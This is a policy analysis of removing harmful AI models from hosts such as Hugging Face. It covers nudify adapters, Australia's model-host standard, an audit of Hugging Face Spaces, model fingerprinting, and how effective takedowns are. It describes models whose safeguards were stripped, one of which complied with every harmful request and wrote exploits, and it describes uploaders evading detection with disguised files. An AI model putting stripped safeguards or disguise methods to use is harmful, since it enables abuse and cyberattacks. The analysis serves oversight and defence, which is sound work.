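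For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament across 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For 26 members, search results still pointed to domains that had gone offline, for example after a seizure. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it. They also want the ban to cover "gateway" sites, which link to a nudify app from a page about a named person, and they found 22 members on such pages.

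Even a well-enforced ban on the sites would leave their technology available. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so new operators can download it too.

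## Removing models from Hugging Face and other model hosts

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for the far right. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 anonymous messages on the board. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

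According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had no content policy for such a model. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment on the model's public discussion page but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser version. Staff eventually blocked all access because they could find no licence or access control that would limit the model to researchers. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could lawfully have used this one to train hate-speech detectors.

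Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but argue that they also contain content. Researchers found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data. If anyone can get an illegal text out of a model with a simple prompt, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the text. Some British laws already treat the two alike. The ban on indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, for example, extends to data that a person can convert into such a picture, and Gorwa and Veale think this must cover some generative models.

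A host judging a model as a tool can consider what its creator intended, how people have used it, or what it is capable of. Intention is the easiest to check because the title and description often reveal it. To check use, the host has to follow events outside the site, and to check capability, it has to run tests. Kilcher's intention for GPT-4chan was easy to check because he introduced it as the worst AI ever, but the decision still took more than three days.

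### Australia's standard for model hosts

The rule closest to takedown for models is in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), the Australian standard it enforced against the UK nudify company. The standard calls a model host a "model distribution platform", which means any service that lets users upload machine learning models and has making models available as one of its purposes. Hugging Face and Civitai clearly qualify, but a developer that publishes only its own models does not. The standard applies to hosts anywhere in the world, but only so far as they serve users in Australia.

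| Section | When the duty applies | What the host must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13(3) | Always | Require uploaders to minimise the risk that their models generate child exploitation or pro-terror material | None set |
| 13(5) | The host learns that an uploader has not done so | Enforce its terms "in an appropriate way" | None set |
| 15(2) | The host learns that someone has used the service to make, find, share or store such material | Remove the material | As soon as practicable |
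| 15(4) | The host learns that someone has used one of its models for this | Take "appropriate action" | None set |
| 22(2) | Always | Run systems that effectively deter and disrupt such use | None set |
| 28 | A user in Australia complains | Acknowledge the complaint and investigate | "Promptly" for the reply, "timely" for the investigation |

Under section 13(3), the host's terms must also give it the right to suspend or delete a model that someone has used to generate this material, restrict access to it, or close the account. A company can ordinarily ignore a breach of its own terms, but section 13(5) legally requires a model host in Australia to act on this kind of breach. If eSafety takes the host to court for failing to act, the host must produce evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate.

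Under Section 15, a host must remove an illegal image, but for a model it need only take "appropriate action", which a note says can include limiting access. Whether an action is appropriate depends partly on whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach. A host would presumably have to delete a fine-tune made to generate child abuse images, but might only have to restrict access to a general image generator that a few people had misused. This flexibility makes sense, because deleting a general model affects many more people than deleting an image. But that doesn't explain why the standard sets no deadline for models, even for an adapter with no lawful purpose, when a removal notice for a single picture normally allows 24 hours.

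The duty in section 15(4) also begins only after somebody has misused the model and the host has found out. Section 13(5) can apply earlier, since an uploader who took no precautions has broken the terms even if nobody has misused the model yet.

Sections 14(2) and 15(4) depend on what people generate with a model, not on what it could do, and neither covers cyber or biological danger as such. If a model on Hugging Face could guide a novice through making a pathogen, section 15(4) would apply only once the host knew that someone had used the model to produce pro-terror material, which includes direct or indirect instruction on carrying out a terrorist act. It would probably not cover a criminal's use of a model to write ransomware for money. Section 14(2), which requires hosts to respond to certain breaches of their terms, also covers "extreme" crime and violence material, so it might cover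 some other instructions.

The standard is oddly lenient about tools that run on a model host's own site. An ordinary AI image service that can produce illegal images must have systems that prevent child exploitation material, and must regularly test its models. A note to the definition exempts model hosts from this category, even if visitors can run the models on the site. A nudify website therefore has stricter duties than Hugging Face does for its Spaces browser tools, although both may produce the same pictures.

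### The terms that Hugging Face changed

In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after warnings from the regulator. Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders to minimise the risk that models they upload will produce such material or pro-terror material.

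If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to take appropriate action, eSafety can use its enforcement powers, including asking a court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The penalty would be for failing to enforce its terms, not for missing a deadline to delete a particular file. eSafety would first have to show that Hugging Face knew about the breach, so a detailed report from a user or eSafety could matter a great deal.

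The change reached further than eSafety's notice to X over the Wakeley video. Australian law could require new terms only for service to Australians, but Hugging Face applied them to every account holder. If it deletes a model for breaking them, the model's page disappears for everyone. eSafety got this without going to court. However, its announcement did not mention any model that Hugging Face had removed, and new terms have little effect if the host rarely enforces them. The changes eSafety described also don't cover fake nudes of adults, which Hugging Face's separate content policy already prohibited.

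### The audit of July 2026

AI Forensics, the nonprofit whose decoy Space appeared earlier, published its full audit of Hugging Face, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), on 28 July 2026. By then the site hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces. The audit draws its evidence from separate tests of safeguards, capability and demand.

To look for safeguards, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any sign of checking the output before the user saw it, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The few with output checks mostly relied on a standard filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

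In the capability test described earlier, seven of the nine models behind top-ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked. The other two refused, and the researchers did not try rewording the request.

To measure demand, the decoy Spaces logged requests and answered each one with an error message. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, 73 per cent of them sexual. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 per cent, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved recognisable people such as celebrities, so a host that searched for famous names would miss most of this use.

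The 3 per cent figure is the share of tools whose own creators had written a filter into the code. The Next Web wrongly described it as the share on which Hugging Face enforces its policy. A code review can't detect a model that refuses requests without a filter, or anything Hugging Face does outside the Space. The sample also excluded private and access-restricted Spaces and favoured popular ones.

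Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but that seems too confident. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that identified users, so one person who kept getting an error could have accounted for ten requests by rewording the same one. People who want to remove a background can use ChatGPT or Gemini, while people those services refuse have more reason to try an obscure Space. A model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its answers by hand. They also could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. These problems make the exact share uncertain, but they don't suggest that demand is small.

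The audit shows that people can easily make fake nudes with tools on Hugging Face, but it did not test whether Hugging Face obeys takedown orders. The researchers told Hugging Face about their findings before publication but did not measure whether it removed the Spaces or how long removal took.

Hugging Face's response appears in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), which cites reporting by *WIRED*. The company acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the audit's web page, described a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. Both claims could be true, because testing a Space once is much easier than screening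 every request to 1.5 million of them. If Hugging Face can identify the dangerous Spaces, it doesn't need to screen the rest. It could require a filter on those it finds and take down any whose creators refuse.

In a letter signed on 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked how many tools Hugging Face had identified and removed, what technical limits prevented filtering, and how a victim could report a model. The letter requested answers by 20 August but was not an order.

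The European Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police portal for illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). None of these first steps required Hugging Face to remove anything.

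### What a notice against a model would have to show

Under the DSA, Hugging Face must accept notices about illegal uploads, like any other host, and apply its own rules proportionately. The extra duties for very large platforms begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gorwa and Veale point out that model hosts tend to fall below this threshold because relatively few developers use them, even though what those developers build affects many other people. GitHub, the much older software-sharing site, reported only 11 to 12 million EU users in 2023. The Commission did not include Hugging Face when it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, which brought the number of designated companies to 28 according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. A threshold based on visitors makes sense for social media but is a poor guide to the risk from a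 model host, because one person can download a model and offer it to millions through another website.

A host that ignores a notice risks liability only if the notice makes the illegality obvious. European courts ask whether a "diligent economic operator" could have recognised it. For a model, the sender would have to identify the file, name the law it breaks, and provide evidence the host's staff could check quickly.

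Finding a legal basis for removal may be the harder part, because a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal. Showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not by itself show that it breaks a law. Complaints about nudify tools have a clearer basis under the EU's new ban, at least when the system is on the market without reasonable safeguards.

The evidence could be easy or hard to check. If an adapter's page names an actress and displays fake nudes of her, staff can check it by looking at the page. If a model has memorised an illegal document, the sender can supply the prompt that reproduces it, and staff can repeat the test in minutes. But a claim that a model makes biological weapons much easier to build might take specialists weeks to assess. Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence requiring scientific analysis would meet the legal test, at least as courts have applied it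 to social media.

One proposal is for hosts to publish templates for "evidence packs", specifying what a complaint about each kind of harm should contain. This would help the staff of a small company, who otherwise have to guess how much proof is enough. The templates work less well for the worst harms. In many countries, a person who generated an illegal image of a child as evidence would be committing a crime, and a pack proving that a model gives working instructions for a weapon would contain those instructions. In such cases, a host would probably do better to rely on a government laboratory or another trusted body that could test the model and report only the result.

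### The Xi Jinping voice models

By November 2023, Hugging Face had removed two models that generated audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. One was named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character that Xi's critics use to mock him. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that similar models of President Joe Biden stayed up. A few weeks earlier, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site and called the block "regrettable".

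A co-founder of Hugging Face removed one of the models, citing a ban on "political activities" in the licence of the voice-conversion software the uploader had used to build it, and Hugging Face's own rules against impersonation without consent. The company publishes the removal requests it receives and had listed ten by November 2023. It had blacked out part of the request about this model, dated 22 August. After journalists reported on an early version of Gorwa and Veale's paper, it revealed more of the request and said that the rights holder had made it. It published no request for the second upload.

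Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were involved, and the evidence fits a more innocent explanation. A host that acts mostly on complaints will usually leave up a model that nobody complains about, and perhaps nobody had complained about the one imitating Biden's singing. That does not make the result fair, because the rule against impersonation applied to both men and only Biden's model stayed up. A government that wanted a satire removed could exploit such a system by finding a friendly rightsholder to complain.

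The licence is a particularly bad basis for removal. Hugging Face lets uploaders choose any licence, so enforcing them all lets thousands of uploaders set its content rules. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a host should at most recognise an approved list of licences whose terms it can apply. GitHub, by comparison, published the full text of a Chinese demand it received in 2021 to remove similar Xi voice tools for harming "national honor and interest". It apparently refused to remove them worldwide, since many remained available from Europe.

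A formal takedown order would have made the dispute over the Xi models much easier to judge, because it would have named the authority and the law and given the uploader a decision to challenge. Informal removal is often quicker, as eSafety and the European police have found, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a state, a company or an individual programmer was behind it.

### General tools and purpose-built fine-tunes

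The main objection to removing models is that lawful users lose a general tool because of what other people do with it. According to The Next Web, defenders of open-source software say that Hugging Face neither builds the undressing tools nor sells them for that purpose. They argue that if storing a misused tool makes the host responsible, GitHub and every cloud provider are responsible too, so safeguards belong in the model and in legislation.

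GitHub's history gives the objection some support. In 2021 it removed code that showed how to break into Microsoft's email servers through flaws hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers were furious, since they routinely publish and study such code so that defenders can test their systems. GitHub then consulted its users and settled on a narrower policy, aimed at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware. A security team might similarly want a language model that doesn't refuse questions about malware.

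The objection is much weaker for purpose-built fine-tunes, because deleting an adapter for making nudes of one actress doesn't deprive anyone of a general tool. Such fine-tunes are often easy to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* identified deepfake models from their names, descriptions and tags, and found that 96 per cent of them targeted women.

Hugging Face has not always removed such files, even when someone reported them. In July 2025 Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of adapters, with explicit file names, for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Most seemed to come from users re-uploading models that Civitai had banned. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* put the number of re-uploaded models at more than 5,000. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed.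 The company removed some but not all, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. It had the exact addresses and its policy plainly prohibited the files, so neither the difficulty of identifying models nor the dual-use problem can explain why it left some up.

Stricter enforcement would give uploaders a reason to disguise their files. Civitai promised human review of images from models marked as depicting real people, but it relied largely on uploaders to mark their own models. Some uploaders gave their files coded names instead of marking them.

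Hugging Face's handling of hacking models shows how little can be learned from a model's label. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October the company took down a version of the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. The same uploader's other models without safeguards, which had vaguer descriptions such as "unrestricted", remained on the site, as did other people's models openly advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated the models differently.

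Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Someone who strips out a model's refusals may have no such purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular program for doing this, says that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". But Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and that without its safeguards it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A model like this can help an attacker however the uploader describes it. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that giving everyone the finished model is different.

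The image-editing models in the AI Forensics audit pose a similar problem, because people also use such models to restore old photographs. Deleting every adapter with an actress's name would not remove these models.

A host could restrict a model's Space instead of deleting its weights. Hugging Face runs Spaces on its own computers, so it has more control over them than over downloaded files. It could turn off a browser tool, require a filter, or make users log in, and researchers could still download the model. Delangue first proposed something like this for GPT-4chan. Gorwa and Veale warn that such restrictions have limited effect, because anyone who can download a model can run it elsewhere. The restrictions should still deter many casual users from making fake nudes.

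This compromise would do almost nothing to stop a skilled person from using a general model to help make a biological weapon, because that person would download the weights. A host would have to restrict the file itself, which means deciding that the danger outweighs every lawful use. Hugging Face's rules offer little guidance on that decision, because they prohibit models designed for harm or promoted for weapons development, and a general model that happens to be good at biology may be neither.

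## What happens to copies after files are taken down

After a takedown, people who kept a copy of the file can upload it somewhere else. This happened with the plans for a 3D-printed gun in 2013, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023, and thousands of image models of real people in 2025. Only the gun plans came down because a government demanded it. Meta itself pursued copies of LLaMA, and the model host Civitai deleted the image models under pressure from payment processors.

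| | Gun plans, 2013 | LLaMA, 2023 | Civitai's real-person models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who demanded removal | The US State Department | Meta, through copyright notices | Civitai, under pressure from payment processors |
| Time online before removal | Four days | About 17 days from the leak to Meta's notice to GitHub | Up to two and a half years |
| Downloads before removal | More than 100,000 | No central count | Almost 15 million by the end of 2024 |
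| Where copies survived | The Pirate Bay and other file-sharing services | BitTorrent | Hugging Face, Tensor.Art |

### The gun plans

Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit that promotes 3D-printed firearms, published the files for a single-shot handgun called the Liberator on 5 May 2013. Three days later, an office of the State Department demanded that Cody Wilson, the nonprofit's founder, take them down, along with files for nine other gun components. The office alleged that the files were "technical data" restricted under arms-export law, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. Users had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in the first two days.

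Wilson withdrew the files on 9 May. By the next day they were on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay (Macpherson 2013, *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*). According to Smithsonian Magazine, the site boasted that in almost ten years it had never taken down a torrent because of outside pressure. Many of the original downloads had gone through Mega, a file host in New Zealand.

Wilson said the State Department wanted the data removed "from public access", which he thought "might be an impossible standard", Motherboard reported. He could delete the files only from his own servers, and he did so about a day after the date on the letter. That was quick compared with compliance with most takedown orders, but the plans remained easy to find.

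The government dropped its position in a 2018 settlement that let Wilson publish again from 1 August. A judge in Seattle then issued a temporary restraining order, and gun-rights activists put the files on another website, according to Fortune (2018).

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download all four sizes of the model through BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. According to CyberScoop, one user asked Meta to add a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

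Meta's notice to GitHub is dated 20 March. According to the public record from GitHub (2023), by the next day GitHub had applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, made up of the one Meta reported and users' copies of it. GitHub did this because the network had more than 100 repositories and Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed equally. This is an efficient way to remove many copies at once, but it would also have removed any copy whose owner had already deleted the disputed material. It did not affect the torrents, where everyone who keeps the file can help supply it.

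### Civitai's ban

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, effective 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned all models of real people, citing the processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

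Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and Civitai's announcement sped them up, 404 Media reports. They collected more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, with a public search tool. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed Civitai and counted 33,804 adapters of real people, so the archivists saved roughly one for every seven. They may well have chosen the popular ones, which would account for much more than a seventh of the use.

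404 Media (2025) reported that other users moved their models to a rival host, Tensor.Art, which soon restricted depictions of real celebrities too, again under pressure from payment processors. That pressure reached a second host without anyone sending a list of web addresses. But uploaders had none of the protections of a takedown order, such as a defined legal trigger or a court appeal. They lost little that deserved protection in this case, but a payment company could use the same pressure against lawful models.

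### Recognising an altered copy

The Civitai archive was a technically easy case. Hugging Face could have used hash matching to find every unaltered model if Civitai had shared the hashes. Hash matching misses altered copies, so researchers have developed fingerprinting methods, which compare features of a model that survive changes such as compression, merging or conversion to another file format.

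*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples numbers from fixed positions in a model's weights and compares them with the same positions in 37 known models. It also compares statistics for each layer. For a typical 15-gigabyte model, it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it identified all 13 parents and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a copy of one model compressed to roughly four bits per number scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

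If an investigator supplies a list of possible parents, the tool can also estimate the proportions in which they were merged. Merging usually means taking a weighted average of several models, so the sample from the merged model is the same weighted average of its parents' samples. The creator of one merge had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Even so, it did not certify the model as a merge, because the remaining mismatch was too large to rule out other explanations.

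Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake such a tool can make, and they describe a match only as "statistically consistent" with descent. This caution is sensible, because a test that makes no errors in 107 tries could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, checking the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would produce more than 80,000 false matches. An authority would need a person to check each match before ordering anything removed.

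Still, searching a whole site for descendants of one banned model now looks feasible, because it takes one comparison per upload rather than one for every possible pair. If each comparison takes two minutes, a hundred computers could check all of Hugging Face in about six weeks. The company could probably do it faster because it already has the files.

Such a search would miss some descendants. The tool found no match for a model whose developer had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, though it did report the difference in layers. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an old one's outputs, because the new weights have no link to the old ones. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that deliberately disguising a model has defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

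Copies with their safeguards stripped out are a particular concern. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) built a fingerprint from a model's safeguards, using the average difference between its internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The fingerprint matched all 76 altered models in their test to the right one of six families. Two models with broken safeguards scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the original, but unrelated models scored below 0.1, so the family was still recognisable. Pruning, which deletes part of a model, lowered similarity further. A pruned model scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of the same original.

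Different kinds of models, and different changes to them, seem to need different fingerprints. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning weakened some weight-based fingerprints, while a method called TrFP scored close to perfect on every fine-tuned model tested. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods designed for text models were poor at identifying models that also handle other media, such as images.

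A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release, typically by training the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt. *FPEdit* (2025) reported no false positives for its planted fingerprints on four models. But merging in more of another model made the fingerprints less likely to survive, and planting doesn't help with models already released without one.

### Reading an adapter's purpose from its weights

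What an adapter makes is often a more urgent question than which file it came from. A moderator often can't lawfully generate a test image to check for suspected child abuse material, and the uploader's description may be false. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to answer the question without generating anything.

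They could not lawfully train abusive adapters either, so they trained harmless ones on faces of adults, youths and children. They then tested whether a program could tell these adapters apart. A LoRA adapter adds a grid of numbers to each of several layers in the original model. The program extracts from each grid the main direction in which the adapter pushes the model's output. That direction depends on the subject the adapter learned, and it stays almost the same if somebody compresses or rescales the file.

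The program scored 0.993 on AUROC, which measures how well a test separates groups (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). After compression to four-bit numbers, the score was 0.990. When Africa and colleagues hid the subject behind a secret trigger word, the program still recognised child subjects with a score of 0.96. They ran it on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it never confidently assigned one to an age group.

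These results are impressive, but they come from tests on a substitute problem. Real abuse adapters combine children with sexual content, and nobody has shown that the method would find them. The method also needs a separate detector for each base model. A host could reasonably use it to decide which uploads to examine first, but an authority would need more evidence to order a takedown.

### When only the output is available

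Investigators often cannot see a model's weights, for example when a nudify site runs the model on its own computers. They then have to judge the model from the site's output, which varies from one request to the next. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes this as much less reliable than examining the weights.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test that compares two models' answers to determine whether one descends from the other. Across more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. If an authority issued takedown orders based on the test alone, 5 to 10 of every 100 would be wrong. The error rate would be higher on a site where true descendants were rarer than in the study. The models studied were also small, with at most four billion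 parameters.

*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for image services that requests many pictures with the same prompt and estimates how many independent ways each picture could vary. The spread of these estimates is characteristic of a model. It distinguished an open model from adapted versions of it with an AUROC of 1.000, and distinguished the open model and its adaptations from unrelated models less reliably, with an AUROC of 0.855. The evaluation covered only five adaptations and five unrelated models, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the method.

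Detecting an adaptation could matter under the EU's ban on nudify tools, which makes a person who deliberately modifies an open model responsible for the result. An operator might claim to be running the standard version and blame its developer. A test like this could help refute that claim, though an authority would want a much larger trial before relying on it.

### What speed is worth

The value of a fast order depends on how many downloads are still to come. Suppose that downloads decline exponentially, so that a share e^(−T/τ) of them still lies ahead at time T after publication. Let c be the share of those on hosts that the order reaches, and d the share of blocked users who get the file elsewhere. Removal at time T then prevents at most this share of all downloads:

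c(1 − d)e^(−T/τ)

Suppose τ = 7 days, c = 0.8 and d = 0.25. Removal after one hour would prevent about 60 per cent of downloads, removal after 24 hours 52 per cent, and removal after 28 days 1 per cent. On these assumptions, Europe's one-hour deadline is a little better than Australia's 24-hour deadline, and both are far better than an investigation that takes a month.

Real downloads often follow a very different pattern. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives cumulative downloads of popular open-weight models at fixed intervals after release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads after a week, 10.3 million after 90 days and 21.5 million after 180. The table below replaces the exponential decline with the actual figures for three harmless mainstream models, but its results are still illustrative because c and d remain guesses.

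| Removal after | Exponential decline, τ = 7 days | MiniMax M2.1 | DeepSeek OCR | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22% | 45% | 59% | 58% |
| 14 days | 8% | 29% | 54% | 55% |
| 30 days | 1% | 20% | 40% | 44% |
| 60 days | Almost 0 | 8% | 16% | 22% |

*Share of downloads prevented. For the three named models, this is the share of downloads in the first 90 days.*

For models like these, a takedown order after a day prevents almost as many downloads as one after an hour, and even an order after a month prevents a large share. MiniMax M2.1, which lost popularity fairly quickly, comes closest to the exponential curve but still has a much longer tail. The gun plans probably followed a steeper curve, since news coverage brought a rush of people in the first days. A model that became notorious for being dangerous might follow a similar curve.

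Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people have a file. Lambert and Brand warn that automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, which inflates the totals, while a company may download it once and serve it to thousands of users. Many of the later downloads in the table may come from people who already had the model, so a late removal probably helps less than it appears to.

An authority would also struggle to predict the curve. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tracked how many fine-tunes people made from each model. Interest typically surged and then faded slowly, but a minority of models took off suddenly, which does not fit a simple exponential decline. From 20 days of data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, but Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million by May 2026,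 more than a year later.

### When one misuse is enough

Counting prevented downloads can mislead if a single misuse would be catastrophic. If n people get a file before it comes down, and each independently misuses it with probability q, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a dangerous model were downloaded as often as gpt-oss-120b, a takedown after a week that removed every online copy would prevent 98 per cent of the downloads in the first 180 days. But 429,000 people would already have the model, counting each download as a separate person. If one in 100,000 of them would misuse it, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 99 per cent, only slightly lower than without the takedown.

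The result depends heavily on q, which nobody knows. If only one person in ten million would misuse the model, the same takedown cuts the chance of at least one misuse from 88 per cent to 4 per cent. At one in 100,000, that chance barely changes, but the expected number of misuses falls from 215 to about four. If each misuse were an attack that could kill people, that reduction would be a very large benefit.

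Both formulas treat everyone as alike, which probably overstates how well a takedown works. Someone planning an attack has more reason than most to download the model early, and to look for it elsewhere if it has been removed. An order would then mostly prevent downloads by people who were never dangerous. People who already have the file can also share it, so n keeps growing after the removal.

### Can a developer revoke a licence?

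Ordinary open-source licences do not let a developer who regrets releasing a model withdraw everyone's permission to use it, which is why Microsoft's WizardLM 2 stayed in circulation. The people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA model had never received a licence from Meta, so Meta had none to revoke and had to rely on its claim to own the copyright.

The revocable licence that Gagnon and colleagues propose would also give developers milder options, such as forbidding a harmful use or requiring all users to switch to a corrected version. That might suit a company that discovered a weakness in its model's safeguards soon after release. But the licence would not let a developer cut off one suspicious customer.

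Revocation would mainly stop users who obey licences, such as a bank with a legal department, because criminals would ignore the notice. Gagnon and colleagues themselves think the licence text alone is unlikely to make every downstream user comply. Their proposed grace period is fair to businesses, but it would also give people time to save copies, as Civitai's did.

### Is takedown futile?

Wilson thought the gun plans had already spread too far to stop. After 100,000 downloads, he told Popular Science (2013), "we win". When the files returned in 2018, Fortune also called their spread "impossible to stop". An order can even draw attention to the file. Gizmodo Australia repeated a claim that the gun plans had become the most downloaded item on The Pirate Bay, and argued that forbidding people to have them would only make people want them more.

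This evidence shows that a determined person could still get the plans, but not whether fewer people got them than if Defense Distributed had kept them on its own website. Neither Wilson nor the press had figures for that comparison.

Most people seem to use prominent models. Bhandari and colleagues found that 249 of about 714,000 models on Hugging Face accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. Quality explains part of this, but a file that is missing from the main sites and search results is unlikely to become one of the most downloaded. The people who archived the Civitai models evidently understood that files need to be easy to find, since someone made the archive searchable.

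Free hosting also matters, much more for large files than for small ones. An adapter takes up only a few megabytes, so its owner can put it almost anywhere. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. BitTorrent users can share the work of distributing a file that size, but casual users need the patience to download it and a powerful computer to run it.

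Civitai offers the best evidence that enforcement can reduce supply. It strictly prohibited photorealistic models of children, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. *Deepfakes on Demand* found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic minors. The site had much looser rules about adults, and at the same time hosted more than 34,000 models of celebrities. Fear of prison surely deterred some uploaders too, so the difference isn't due only to the site's rules.

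When Civitai banned models of real adults, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper makers of fake pornography, "at least temporarily". The later evidence is mixed. Users lost their largest supplier, but they moved thousands of models to Hugging Face. Traffic to nudify websites, which don't need a separate adapter for each victim, also grew strongly over the following year. Nobody has measured whether the ban reduced the total number of fake nudes.

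Anyone can also replace a deleted adapter. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that making a new one takes as few as 20 pictures of the victim and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. That is easy for an enthusiast but enough trouble to deter many people who would have downloaded a ready-made file. Fairly few enthusiasts supply these files to everyone else. One user had uploaded 975 of Civitai's celebrity models, and Transformer found that a few accounts had moved much of the collection to Hugging Face. A host could slow the next re-upload considerably more by banning those accounts and blocking the hashes of their files than by deleting models one at a time.

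## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing an export control on two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The United States normally uses export controls to keep goods such as advanced chips from certain foreign buyers. The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after receiving it, so Americans lost access too. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for about 18 days.

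### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

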